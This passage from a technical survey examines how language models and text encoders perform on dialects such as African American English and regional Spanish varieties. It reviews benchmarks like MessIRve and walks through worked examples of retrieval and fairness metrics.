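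Yang ran tweets in African American Language (AAL) and their standard English rewrites through seven tokenizers, including those of BERT, an encoder, and T5. The AAL versions took on average seven more tokens per hundred words. Yang also used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules to convert standard English into other varieties. The Appalachian, AAL and Chicano versions usually took more tokens than the original, while the Indian and Singaporean versions took fewer.

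Those token counts are a poor guide to performance. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used the same program to rewrite test questions for three generative models. Singaporean English had low token counts in Yang's study, but it lowered accuracy the most on two of the three question sets. This may be partly because the Singaporean rules drop words such as articles and prepositions, which shortens the text but makes it harder to interpret.

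Yang tested the tokenizer's role more directly by giving nine models reasoning problems in both varieties, cut first into the usual pieces and then into single characters. If the pieces were the cause, the gap in accuracy should have shrunk with characters, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four. In 93% of the paired problems, the models were less certain about the next token when reading AAL, with either way of cutting the text. (Yang writes in the introduction that characters narrowed this gap in certainty, but reports no systematic change in the results section.) A simple classifier could also tell from a model's internal vectors which variety the model was reading, with at least 99% accuracy for the usual pieces and at least 86% for characters.

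So splitting words into pieces when a model reads them explains little of the gap. Yang's test can't rule out an effect during training, because all nine models learned English from text split in the usual way. A model trained on individual characters might have given different results.

### Is scarce text the cause?

A model trained on little text in a variety should predict that text poorly. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 47 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. Pan and colleagues measured perplexity with a model trained on FineWeb, a corpus with very few documents in AAL. The table compares perplexity on science questions with GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the same questions.

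| Variety of the question | Perplexity after rewriting (about 47 before) | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 94 | −0.1 |
| Appalachian English | 153 | −0.5 |
| Southern English | 224 | −0.5 |
| AAL | 241 | −0.7 |
| Indian English | 493 | −1.2 |
| Singaporean English | 1,196 | −1.6 |

The varieties rank in the same order in both columns, but a 25-fold rise in perplexity lowered accuracy by less than two points. To make the test harder, the rewriting program applies rare rules more often than speakers do, which probably inflates the perplexities. However, Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which AAL written by people lowered scores more than AAL produced by rules.

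The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 20% in accuracy, can mislead because it counts only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. The largest fall, 21.6 points, is for the small model Gemma 2B on Singaporean versions of a broad exam. Over all the questions in that comparison, the model scored 34.1% in both varieties. It was partly guessing, so any rewording would have turned some lucky right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones.

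Yang measured the loss directly on human-written AAL and found it higher than on standard English in all nine models, by 0.56 on average, which corresponds to a perplexity about 75% higher.

Yang also compared texts by their gradients, the lists of small adjustments a model would make if it trained on each text. The gradients for AAL and standard English versions of the same problem had an average cosine of 0.35, while those for two unrelated problems in standard English had 0.57. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters in a standard English text gave 0.36, about the same as switching to AAL. The variety of a text therefore affected the gradient's direction more than its content did. This pattern held whether or not the model solved the problem.

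These results are consistent with scarcity causing the gap, but they don't prove it. Yang trained no models and says the experiments can't identify when the disparities arise. Perplexity and gradients are measured on a finished model, and a variety far from the standard would still score as unusual even with a fair share of the training data. The direct test is to train the same encoder on different mixtures of text and compare the results. *BERnaT* (2025) does this for Basque.

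### What later training adds

In a later stage of chatbot training, a reward model, a program that scores answers, steers the chatbot towards answers that people prefer. Yang tested ten reward models by giving them the same problem and answer, with the problem written in either standard English or AAL. Eight showed a statistically significant difference in scores between the two varieties, but the differences were small and varied by subject. On average, scores were higher for standard English in algorithm problems and for AAL in planning problems. Single tokens that occur only in dialect text also scored higher than tokens found only in standard text.

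Encoders for search don't normally go through this stage, so the findings say little about them. The closest equivalent is contrastive training. Yang tested one model that had been through it, Google's EmbeddingGemma, by comparing the embeddings of each standard text with those of altered versions. For the texts that Multi-VALUE had rewritten, the average cosine was above 0.98 in all five varieties, higher than for any misspelled or translated version. For the tweets in AAL and their human-written rewrites, it was lower:

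| Version compared with the standard English tweet | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Some letters swapped | 0.956 |
| Some letters inserted | 0.951 |
| AAL original | 0.92 |
| 15% of letters deleted | 0.840 |
| Translations into six languages | 0.534 to 0.872 |
| Unrelated text | 0.41 |

EmbeddingGemma evidently represents the two versions as close in meaning, though 0.92 is less close than it sounds. It corresponds to an angle of 23 degrees, twice the angle for 0.98, and the AAL tweets were further from their rewrites than texts with scrambled letters were from their originals. The rule-made versions probably score higher because rules change the grammar but leave nearly all the content words alone, while real dialect also uses different words, such as *canguil* for *palomitas*.

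A high cosine between two versions of a query also doesn't guarantee the same search results. A search engine ranks passages by small differences, and a shift of 23 degrees can easily move a competing passage to the top. In Yang's reasoning tests on generative models, AAL text stayed closer to the standard version than misspelled text did in the models' internal representations, yet it lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, compared with at most 1.23 for misspellings and translations.

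### Spanish encoders on an inference test

The main test for Spanish that includes encoders is *Lost in Variation?* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2025). It uses natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The team took 621 sentence pairs written by Basque speakers, translated them into Spanish with the chatbot Claude, and checked the translations by hand. Six people, two from Cuba and one each from Ecuador, Uruguay, Andalusia and Tenerife, then rewrote sentences as they would say them at home.

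The two encoders, XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa, learned the task from about 392,000 examples, either in English or in machine-translated Spanish. In a third set-up, software translated the Spanish test into English. The chatbots, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, received instructions and a few examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Type | Standard Spanish | Regional Spanish | Loss, points |
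|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained in English | encoder | 74.0 | 73.1 | 1.0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained in Spanish | encoder | 74.6 | 73.7 | 0.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, test translated | encoder | 73.9 | 71.8 | 2.1 |
| mDeBERTa, trained in English | encoder | 74.1 | 71.6 | 2.6 |
| mDeBERTa, trained in Spanish | encoder | 72.3 | 70.8 | 1.5 |
| mDeBERTa, test translated | encoder | 72.3 | 69.9 | 2.4 |
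| Llama 3.1 70B, best instructions | chatbot | 77.3 | 75.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, best instructions | chatbot | 77.0 | 74.6 | 2.4 |

The encoders lost less than one point on Spanish in only two of the six set-ups, although the paper describes the loss as under one point in most cases. They lost between 2.4 and 4.2 points on Basque dialects, which differ much more from standard Basque.

Bengoetxea and colleagues also report that the Spanish difference is highly significant. Their test used one regional version of each pair, and accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 74.6% for standard Spanish. But the difference is only about ten examples out of 621, and a standard test comparing the two percentages gives a p-value of around 0.5. The loss is plausible because it appears in every row, but it is too small to measure well with this many examples.

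Accuracy differed more between varieties. XLM-RoBERTa trained in Spanish was right on 85% of the Ecuadorian examples, 82% of the Uruguayan, 79% of the Cuban, 71% of the Andalusian and 62% of those from Tenerife. The two lowest scores were for varieties spoken in Spain, which would not be expected if exposure to Peninsular text were the only factor. The writers from Ecuador and Uruguay had mostly changed words and grammar and kept the standard spelling. The others often spelled words as they pronounce them, for example *mihma* for *misma* and *dehpedía* for *despedida*. The tokenizer probably splits respelled words into more and rarer pieces, so tokenization may matter more for phonetic spelling than for regional vocabulary.

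The ranking is uncertain. The writers worked mostly on different sentences, and Tenerife's may have been harder. The published percentages are also consistent with samples of only 39 examples for Uruguay and 117 for Tenerife. Some changes in the high-scoring group, such as replacing *construcción futura* ("future construction") with *nuevos edificios* ("new buildings"), weren't especially regional. The test is better evidence about spelling than about words like *canguil*.

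### Chatbots and regional vocabulary

Two other Spanish studies use only generative models and test whether they can identify which variety a form belongs to. For search, an encoder needs to place *canguil* near *palomitas*, which it can do without any information about Ecuador. The studies are still relevant because they show which varieties had a detectable effect on models trained on similar web text.

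Mayor-Rocher and colleagues wrote 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary, and asked nine models to answer them as a native speaker of each of seven varieties of Spanish. The varieties differ in words such as the verb for standing up, which is *levantarse* in Spain and *pararse* in most of Latin America. All nine models did best on Peninsular Spanish. The table shows how many questions three of them answered correctly.

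| Variety | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peninsular | 29 | 25 | 24 |
| River Plate (Argentina, Uruguay) | 28 | 20 | 10 |
| Chilean | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Caribbean mainland | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| Antillean | 21 | 14 | 11 |
| Andean | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Mexican and Central American | 21 | 15 | 13 |

The models were generally weaker on Latin American varieties, but some did well on River Plate Spanish. GPT-4o did nearly as well on it as on Peninsular Spanish, while Mistral did worse on it than on any of the other six varieties. Most of the models recognised voseo, and the weaker ones failed mainly on vocabulary. The models did poorly on Mexican Spanish despite its many speakers.

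The test has only 30 questions, so one disputed answer can affect a score noticeably. For Spain, the expected answer to one question was *este agua* ("this water"), a common form that grammars treat as an error. Eight of the nine models chose the standard *esta agua* and lost the point. The paper also publishes scores with a penalty for wrong answers, but the plain counts of right answers are safer to use because one penalized score is higher than the number of right answers, which the formula can't produce.

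Kawasaki's test of regional words is far larger, with 10,164 yes-or-no questions and 16,637 multiple-choice ones. On the yes-or-no questions, eight of the ten models did best on words from Spain. Llama 3.1 8B did best on words from Peru, and Qwen2.5 7B on words from Mexico.

The multiple-choice score measures the overlap between the words a model picks and the words people use, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. The best model, GPT-4o, reached only 0.346, and a rule that always picked the first few options got 0.137. On average, the models scored 0.380 for Spain and 0.329 for Argentina. Scores for Chile ranged from 0.125 to 0.152, about the same as the fixed rule's.

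Some of the low scores come from response bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no to almost every yes-or-no question. It accepted only 1.5% of the words that people do use and scored zero for 15 countries, but it outscored four other models on multiple-choice questions. For six of the ten models, a country's rank in one format had almost no relation to its rank in the other.

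## How a gap between varieties is measured

Kawasaki tested the same models on regional words in two question formats and got different country rankings. The gap researchers report therefore depends partly on which score they use and how they design the test.

### Scores for search

A search test needs a set of queries, a collection of passages, and a list of the passages that are relevant to each query. The system ranks the passages for each query, and the score measures how high the relevant ones rank.

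*Recall@100* is the share of a query's relevant passages that appear among the first 100 results:

Recall@100 = relevant passages in the top 100 / all relevant passages

It matters most for the first stage of a search engine.

*MRR* (mean reciprocal rank) looks only at the first relevant result. With *Q* queries, and the first relevant result for query *q* at rank r_q,

MRR = (1/Q) Σ_q 1/r_q

A query that finds nothing relevant adds 0. MRR suits questions that need only one good answer.

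*nDCG@10* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) looks at the first ten results and gives less credit to lower ranks:

DCG@10 = Σ_{i=1..10} rel_i / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (DCG@10 of a perfect ranking)

Here rel_i is 1 if the result at rank *i* is relevant and 0 if not, though some tests use finer grades.

Suppose a Spaniard and a Peruvian each ask the same two questions. The first is about renewing a driving licence, which is called a *carné de conducir* in Spain and a *brevete* in Peru. The second is about a museum's opening hours, and both people word it identically. The collection has two passages relevant to the first question and one relevant to the second.

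| Question | Ranks of relevant passages | Recall@100 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, Spain | 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Licence, Peru | 4 and 120 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Museum, both countries | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Average, Spain | | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Average, Peru | | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

For the Spanish licence question, nDCG@10 is (1 + 1/log₂ 4) / (1 + 1/log₂ 3) = 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92.

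The museum question contains no regional word, and including it halves the gap on every score. A test with mostly questions like this will show a small average gap even if the system fails badly on regional words, so researchers should also report scores on the regional questions separately.

The list of relevant passages can hide a gap too. Nobody can judge every passage in a large collection, so judges usually read only those that existing search systems ranked highly. If all those systems missed a relevant Peruvian passage, the test counts it as irrelevant, and an encoder that finds it gets no credit.

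### Scores for filters

A filter can flag a harmful post (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN). It can also flag a harmless post (a false positive, FP) or leave it up (a true negative, TN). The usual scores are:

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful posts that the filter flags). It ignores true negatives, so it can hide a large difference in how a filter treats harmless posts. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless posts in each of two varieties:

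| | TP | FN | FP | TN | False negative rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 68 | 32 | 2 | 98 | 32% | 2% | 0.80 |
| Variety B | 96 | 4 | 44 | 56 | 4% | 44% | 0.80 |

The F1 for harmful posts is the same in both varieties, but speakers of A get weak protection from abuse, while speakers of B have almost half of their harmless posts removed. Many papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless posts. Here it is 0.83 for A and 0.75 for B, which shows a gap but not which kind of error causes it.

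*Equalized odds* is a fairness condition that requires both error rates to be the same for every group:

P(flag | harmful, A) = P(flag | harmful, B)

P(flag | harmless, A) = P(flag | harmless, B)

The filter in the example misses equalized odds by 28 points on harmful posts and by 42 points on harmless ones. A filter that flags half of all posts at random would satisfy equalized odds but be useless.

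F1 also depends on the share of posts that are harmful. If only 100 of 10,000 posts are harmful and the error rates stay the same, the filter flags 198 harmless posts in A and 4,356 in B. F1 falls to 0.37 for A and 0.04 for B. Comparing F1 between varieties is therefore risky unless both test sets have the same share of harmful posts. All of these scores are reliable only if the people who labelled the posts understood them, which is doubtful for regional slang.

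### The same content in two varieties

In a paired comparison, researchers write the same content in two varieties, so that ideally only the variety differs. They can rewrite the text by hand, with rules or with a language model.

Speakers of the variety usually produce the most natural text, but their rewrites can change the meaning as well as the dialect. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, asked people from six regions to rewrite 400 test items, producing 2,400 dialect versions. Reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites had lost the original meaning and that only 58.4% were fully authentic. The ten chat models in the study scored an average of 2.8 points lower on the rewrites. Changes in meaning could explain part of that drop, unless the team removed the faulty items.

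The team also picked sentences with many words that vary by region. This makes the test sensitive, but the gap it measures is probably larger than the gap in ordinary messages.

The question-answering task is the closest to search, because only the question was rewritten in dialect and the passage with the answer stayed in standard Vietnamese. This task had the largest average loss, 5.2 points, and the loss reached 9.8 points for the dialects spoken around Hue.

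Loosely rewritten test sentences can lower scores for every system. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues found low scores for all the systems they compared on translation between Spanish and Asturian, and noted that the Asturian test sentences are free translations.

Rewriting text with rules is cheaper and easier to control. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) introduced the program that Yang and Pan later used to rewrite English. Its 189 rules for 50 dialects come from a catalogue compiled by 87 linguists. One rule produces *He speak English*. The program always applies a rule if the feature it produces is obligatory in the dialect, but only 30% of the time if the feature is rare.

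The team had 72 speakers of ten dialects check the output. Of the 92 rules with enough examples, 74 were right more than 95% of the time. Only one speaker checked urban African American English. Errors add up when the program applies several rules to one sentence. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the rewritten questions in Chicano English and 66.1% of those in Indian English, and they corrected or reworded the rest.

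These corrections show how much the program exaggerates. The table gives two encoders' scores on questions about a passage. F1 here measures how much the words in the encoder's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Encoder | Standard English | Indian English, rules only | Indian English, corrected by speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.2 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| RoBERTa | 81.8 | 76.1 | 77.7 |

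Ziems and colleagues say the rules slightly overestimate the loss, but the loss with rules alone is 31% larger than the loss on the corrected questions for BERT and 39% larger for RoBERTa. The corrected questions started as the program's output, so they may still contain more dialect features than speakers would use.

The program doesn't change vocabulary, which pushes the error in the opposite direction. A similar program for Spanish could turn *tú vienes* into *vos venís*, but it would need a separate word list to turn *carné de conducir* into *brevete*. Ziems and colleagues know of no comparable catalogue for other languages.

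A model can fail on a dialect question because it misreads the question or because the question is worded differently from the documents. Ziems and colleagues separated these causes with a task in which a model turns a question into a database query. The tables contain no running text, but T5-3B's score still fell from 71.7% to 60.7% on Singaporean English. So misreading the question can lower a model's score a lot by itself.

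A language model can also do the rewriting, changing vocabulary as well as grammar. But it can only use regional words it has learned, and in Kawasaki's test even the best chat model did poorly on them. It may also exaggerate the variety or tidy up the sentence. A test built this way will probably lack the rare words that encoders handle worst, so it could understate the gap.

### Text as people wrote it

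The alternative is to collect texts that people wrote for their own purposes and sort them by country or with a dialect classifier. MessIRve, for example, sorts Spanish search questions by country. Such texts reflect how people actually write, but the groups differ in more than wording.

Differences in topic can create a score gap between countries even when dialect has no effect. Suppose an encoder scores 0.5 on tax questions and 0.8 on recipes, whichever country they come from. If 60% of the Peruvian questions and 20% of the Spanish ones are about tax, the encoder scores 0.62 on the Peruvian set and 0.74 on the Spanish set, and the 0.12 gap comes entirely from topic. Local names such as SUNAT, Peru's tax agency, have a similar effect. Researchers can reduce both problems by comparing questions on the same topic and scoring questions with local names separately.

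Wrong labels usually shrink the gap. Let S_A and S_B be the true scores of two varieties, e_A the share of texts labelled A that are really B, and e_B the share labelled B that are really A. If the mislabelled texts are typical of their true variety, then

measured gap = (1 − e_A − e_B) (S_A − S_B)

If 10% of the texts in one group and 20% in the other belong to the other group's variety, the test shows only 70% of the true gap. Using a dialect classifier to select texts can also make the gap look larger than it is for most people, because the classifier most easily recognises texts with many dialect features. If researchers keep only the texts it labels with high confidence, they leave out the many that speakers write in nearly standard language.

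The two designs complement each other. If an encoder does much worse on natural Peruvian questions than on natural Peninsular ones, but equally well on Peruvian and Peninsular versions of the same question, differences in topic or local knowledge are a more likely cause than dialect.

### Points, percentages and chance

The absolute gap is the difference between two scores, and the relative gap divides that difference by a reference score, usually the one for the standard variety:

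absolute gap = S_standard − S_regional

relative gap = (S_standard − S_regional) / S_standard

Ziems and colleagues found that BERT scored 77.2 on standard English and 61.5 on Singaporean English generated by rules. The gap is 15.7 points, or 20% of the standard score. They report it as 25.4% because they divide by the lower, Singaporean score, but in their database task they divide by the standard score. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the two scores.

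Relative gaps also become extreme when the reference score is close to zero. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap of −1,163% for recognising names in Sorbian varieties, so the other varieties scored more than twelve times as high as the reference variety. This one group lowers the task's average gap to −28.6%, which makes dialects appear to do better than standard forms.

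A small gap may only mean that a model does badly everywhere. Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model that Tran and colleagues tested, had no gap on a three-answer task because it scored 33%, no better than guessing, in standard Vietnamese and in all six dialect groups. Across all tasks, the gap averaged about 1.5 points for Vistral 7B and 1.0 for GPT-4o, but their scores on standard Vietnamese were 51.3 and 77.8.

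One remedy is to subtract what guessing would achieve. Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025), in *La Leaderboard*, do this for their public ranking of generative models:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Suppose accuracy on a three-way task falls from 60% in standard Spanish to 50% in a regional variety, a relative gap of 17%. Random guessing would score about 33%. Normalising the scores to account for this gives 0.40 and 0.25, a relative gap of 37.5%.

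### How certain a gap is

A test uses a sample of questions, and another sample would give a slightly different gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

Paired tests can give narrower intervals because both varieties face the same questions. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number that a system gets right only in the standard wording, and *c* the number it gets right only in the regional wording. Then

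gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. Suppose a system answers 75% of standard questions correctly and 73% of regional ones:

| Design | Gap, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 600 different questions in each variety | 2.0 | −3.0 to 7.0 |
| The same 600 questions, b = 24 and c = 12 | 2.0 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| The same 600 questions, b = 60 and c = 48 | 2.0 | −1.4 to 5.4 |

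The gap becomes less certain as more answers change in either direction. Papers should therefore report both *b* and *c*, but some give only the losses. Tran and colleagues report a harmful-flip rate, the share of items that a model gets right in the standard form and wrong in the dialect. This rate averaged 6.5% for the central Vietnamese dialects, while the average score fell by 3.9 points. Much of the difference between these figures probably comes from items that models got right only in dialect.

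For scores such as nDCG@10, which are not simply right or wrong, researchers can use a paired bootstrap, as Ziems and colleagues did for their F1 scores. A program draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the test contains, and then recalculates the gap. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the gaps form the 95% confidence interval.

Detecting small differences in filter errors takes a lot of text. A researcher needs about 1,800 harmless posts in each variety to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 10% to 13%. Even if no gaps existed, testing 21 countries at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one "significant" gap by chance.

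These calculations account for chance in the choice of questions, but fine-tuning an encoder also involves chance. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) compares new encoders from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center with older ones. On one Spanish classification task, XLM-RoBERTa scored 22%, while the five other encoders scored between 86% and 88%. The team attributes the low score to instability. Most cases are less extreme, but a dialect gap of one or two points is convincing only if it persists when researchers retrain the encoder from different random starting points.

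### Benchmarks that report by variety

*Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) is an early comparison across languages. It covers commercial and open systems for machine translation and speech recognition, with about 30 dialects for each task. Spanish appears only in the speech test, with eight varieties, and its results differed less between varieties than those of most other languages.

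For translation, each dialect's score was expressed as a percentage of the best dialect's score. This produces a gap even if the system serves every dialect equally well, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck. With eight equally served dialects, the top score would be about 1.4 standard errors above the mean, on average.

The team also looked for factors associated with a small gap. The strongest was similarity in vocabulary to the best-scoring dialect, with a correlation of 0.69 for translation into English and 0.48 for translation out of it. A dialect's population size had almost no relation to its translation quality (correlations of −0.13 and 0.04).

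*DIALECTBENCH*, by Faisal and colleagues, combines existing datasets for ten text tasks and 281 varieties, sorted into 40 groups of related varieties. It uses two encoders, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, for most tasks and measures the relative gap between each variety and the best-resourced one in its group.

They conclude that gaps within groups tend to grow when they fine-tune the encoders on a group's own data instead of on English. Their averages clearly support this only for dependency parsing (working out which words depend on which), where the gap rose from 15.7% to 26.4%. The gap hardly changed for labelling parts of speech and almost disappeared for topic classification.

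The benchmark includes neither search nor hate-speech detection. It compares Spanish by country in dialect identification, but that task measures whether a model can recognise a variety, not how well it works for people who write in it. For many tasks, the data for different varieties also come from different sources, so one variety's test may be harder than another's. Faisal and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison needs parallel texts.

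Faisal and colleagues show why one average per language is not enough. If a system scores 0.80 for Mexico and 0.50 for Nicaragua, the plain average is 0.65. Weighting by native speakers raises it to 0.78, because Mexico has 130 million and Nicaragua 7 million, so Nicaragua's poor result barely affects the average. They therefore report both averages, together with the lowest score and the spread.

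### One score for Spanish

Recent evaluations of Spanish encoders rarely allow a comparison between varieties. Tamayo and colleagues tested their models on EvalES, a set of seven Spanish tasks, and reported one score per task. They warn that the training data may underrepresent Latin American Spanish and that search built on the models could disadvantage some dialects, but their results don't show whether such a disadvantage exists.

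The team's two new Spanish tests wouldn't show a gap between varieties either. One consists of articles from the *Boletín Oficial del Estado*, Spain's official gazette. The other tests search on biomedical abstracts, using queries written by a chatbot. On the search test, MrBERT-es reached an nDCG@10 of 53.5 out of 100, against 34.2 for its multilingual parent. This is a large gain, but the score doesn't measure whether a patient in Guatemala would find the right abstract.

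The 22 Spanish datasets in *La Leaderboard* could support a regional comparison because they cover the varieties of Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. However, the leaderboard ranks generative models rather than text encoders, and its website groups results by language, so a model that does well on Spain's tests and badly on Chile's is rated on Spanish as a whole.

*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) expanded MTEB, the main public ranking for embedding models, to over 500 tasks in more than 250 languages. Contributors must state which dialects a dataset contains, so a researcher could look up the variety behind a Spanish test. However, the published averages are grouped by task category rather than dialect.

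The choice of Spanish datasets is also limited. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) counted the datasets in the ranking as it stood in December 2025. They found 17 for Spanish, including three for retrieval, and 67 for English, including 16 for retrieval. They analysed Spanish as one language.

To save computing time, Enevoldsen and colleagues shortened the benchmark in a way that could remove regional tests. They repeatedly dropped the task whose scores were easiest to predict from the scores on other tasks. They kept a task if dropping it would leave a language without any test in its category, but they describe no such protection for varieties. Suppose someone added a Chilean version of an existing Spanish test, and every encoder scored ten points lower on it. The original scores would predict the Chilean ones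 perfectly, so the procedure would treat the Chilean test as redundant.

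## Search in Spanish across twenty-one countries

Regional words cause different problems for lexical and dense retrieval. MessIRve, a large test of Spanish search, evaluates both and reports scores by country, although its design makes the effect of dialect hard to isolate.

### When no word matches

BM25, the usual formula for lexical retrieval, gives a passage *D* this score for a query *Q*:

BM25(Q, D) = Σ_t IDF(t) · f(t, D) (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, D) + k₁ (1 − b + b |D| / L) ]

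IDF(t) = ln[ 1 + (N − n_t + 0.5) / (n_t + 0.5) ]

The sum runs over the query's words *t*. f(t, D) is the number of times the word occurs in passage D, |D| is the passage's length, and L is the average passage length. N is the number of passages in the index and n_t is the number that contain the word, so IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. The constant k₁ limits how much repetition of a word can add to the score, and b sets the penalty for long passages.

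Suppose a driver in Lima types *requisitos para brevete* ("requirements for a driving licence"). The right passage reads *Para obtener la licencia de conducir hay que aprobar un examen médico* ("to obtain a driving licence you have to pass a medical examination"). The index holds 14,047,759 passages, the same number as MessIRve's. For illustration, *requisitos* occurs in 20,000 of them, *licencia* in 30,000, *conducir* in 25,000 and *brevete* in 40. If every passage has average length and contains each matching word once, the fraction in the formula equals 1, and each matching word adds its IDF to the score.

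| Passage | *requisitos para brevete* | *requisitos para licencia de conducir* | *requisitos para carné de conducir* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical examination for drivers (the right answer) | 0 | 12.48 | 6.33 |
| University admission, with the word *requisitos* | 6.55 | 6.55 | 6.55 |
| Biography of a footballer who lost his *brevete* | 12.76 | 0 | 0 |

BM25 gives the right passage a score of zero for the Peruvian query, so the passage won't appear in the results. For the query from Spain, it matches *conducir* but still ranks the passage about universities slightly higher. BM25 therefore penalises anyone who uses a different word from the passage, whether or not their variety is scarce on the web.

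A page explaining how to get a *brevete* would easily rank first because the word has a high IDF. Most lexical systems also drop common words such as *para* and trim word endings, so *requisito* matches *requisitos*. Trimming does not help match synonyms with different stems.

### When one word shifts the vector

A dense retrieval engine ranks passages by the cosine between their embeddings and the query's. An apricot is an *albaricoque* in Spain and a *chabacano* in Mexico, while in much of the Spanish-speaking world *chabacano* means "vulgar". Suppose a Spaniard and a Mexican each ask about the vitamins in apricots, and the encoder represents *chabacano* as a fruit but does not clearly distinguish it from other fruits.

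In this toy example, each embedding has only three numbers. They stand for how much the text concerns vitamins, apricots and other fruit.

| Text | Embedding | Length of vector |
|---|---|---|
| Passage on vitamins in apricots | (2, 2, 1) | 3 |
| Passage on vitamins in plums | (2, 1, 2) | 3 |
| Query with *albaricoque* | (6, 3, 2) | 7 |
| Query with *chabacano* | (6, 2, 3) | 7 |

For the Spaniard's query, the cosine is (12 + 6 + 2) / (7 × 3) = 0.95 with the apricot passage and (12 + 3 + 4) / (7 × 3) = 0.90 with the plum passage. For the Mexican's query the two values swap, so the plum passage ranks first.

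The two queries have a cosine similarity of 48/49 = 0.98, about the same as EmbeddingGemma gave for English texts and their rule-made dialect versions. But the only relevant passage drops from first to second place, which lowers nDCG@10 from 1 to 0.63 and leaves Recall@100 unchanged. In an index of millions of passages, ten or more irrelevant passages may be close enough to the query to rank above the relevant one, which would lower nDCG@10 to 0.

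Adding lexical retrieval can help with some queries. An encyclopedia article on apricots may list regional names in its opening paragraph, and BM25 would find that paragraph from *chabacano*. If the index stores every paragraph separately, BM25 would still miss a paragraph on vitamins that doesn't use the word.

### How MessIRve collects questions and answers

*MessIRve* (Valentini, Cotik and colleagues, 2025) contains questions from the United States and 20 countries where Spanish is an official language. It excludes Equatorial Guinea because that country has no Google domain of its own.

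The team started with 120 question openings, such as *qué*, *cómo* and *dónde*, and included spellings without accents. In March and April 2024 they sent these to Google's autocomplete service, which suggests popular ways to finish a query, specifying the country each time. They then added letters and words to the openings to get more suggestions.

To find answers, the team added the word "wikipedia" to each question and ran a Google search. Google sometimes shows a *featured snippet*, an extract that it places above the other results. If the snippet came from Spanish Wikipedia, they used the whole paragraph containing it as the relevant passage. Otherwise they discarded the question. The search systems then had to find that paragraph among the 14,047,759 paragraphs of Spanish Wikipedia.

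The resulting dataset has 537,730 training questions and 156,528 test questions. The team split them by Wikipedia article, so no article provides answers for both training and testing. Single-country test sets range from 4,234 questions for the United States to 8,099 for Mexico.

Much of this material is not regional, despite the country labels. Google suggested 101,359 of the test questions, or 65%, regardless of the country setting. The lists for single countries also overlap. Across training and test, they contain about 650,000 entries but only about 237,000 different questions, so the average question appears in nearly three lists. An encoder receives only the text of a question, so it ranks the passages identically for every country that shares it. Scores on shared questions can differ between countries only if Google chose a different paragraph in each.

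Some questions also can't be answered reliably without a country setting. Valentini and colleagues told raters to accept *cómo se llama el presidente* ("what is the president's name") as clear, because a user means the president of their own country. The team set the country for Google, but the encoders received no country information.

Three paid native speakers checked 100 questions with their answers. By majority vote, 93% of the questions were understandable, 88% were unambiguous and 97% of the passages were relevant. The raters often disagreed about which items were bad, and their agreement on relevance, corrected for chance, was only 0.09 (Fleiss' kappa). Four members of the team, all Argentine, checked another 650 pairs and judged 90.2% of the passages relevant. The results aren't broken down by country, so they don't show whether the answers to Nicaraguan questions, for example, are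 as good as those to Argentine ones.

### Five systems

Valentini and colleagues compared BM25 with four dense systems:

- MIRACL-mdpr-es, an encoder with 178 million parameters that its developers fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions, and then on Spanish questions from MIRACL, a multilingual search test.
- E5-large, a multilingual encoder with 560 million parameters, built on XLM-RoBERTa.
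- OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a commercial model whose size and training data are not public.
- E5-large after further training on MessIRve's own training questions.

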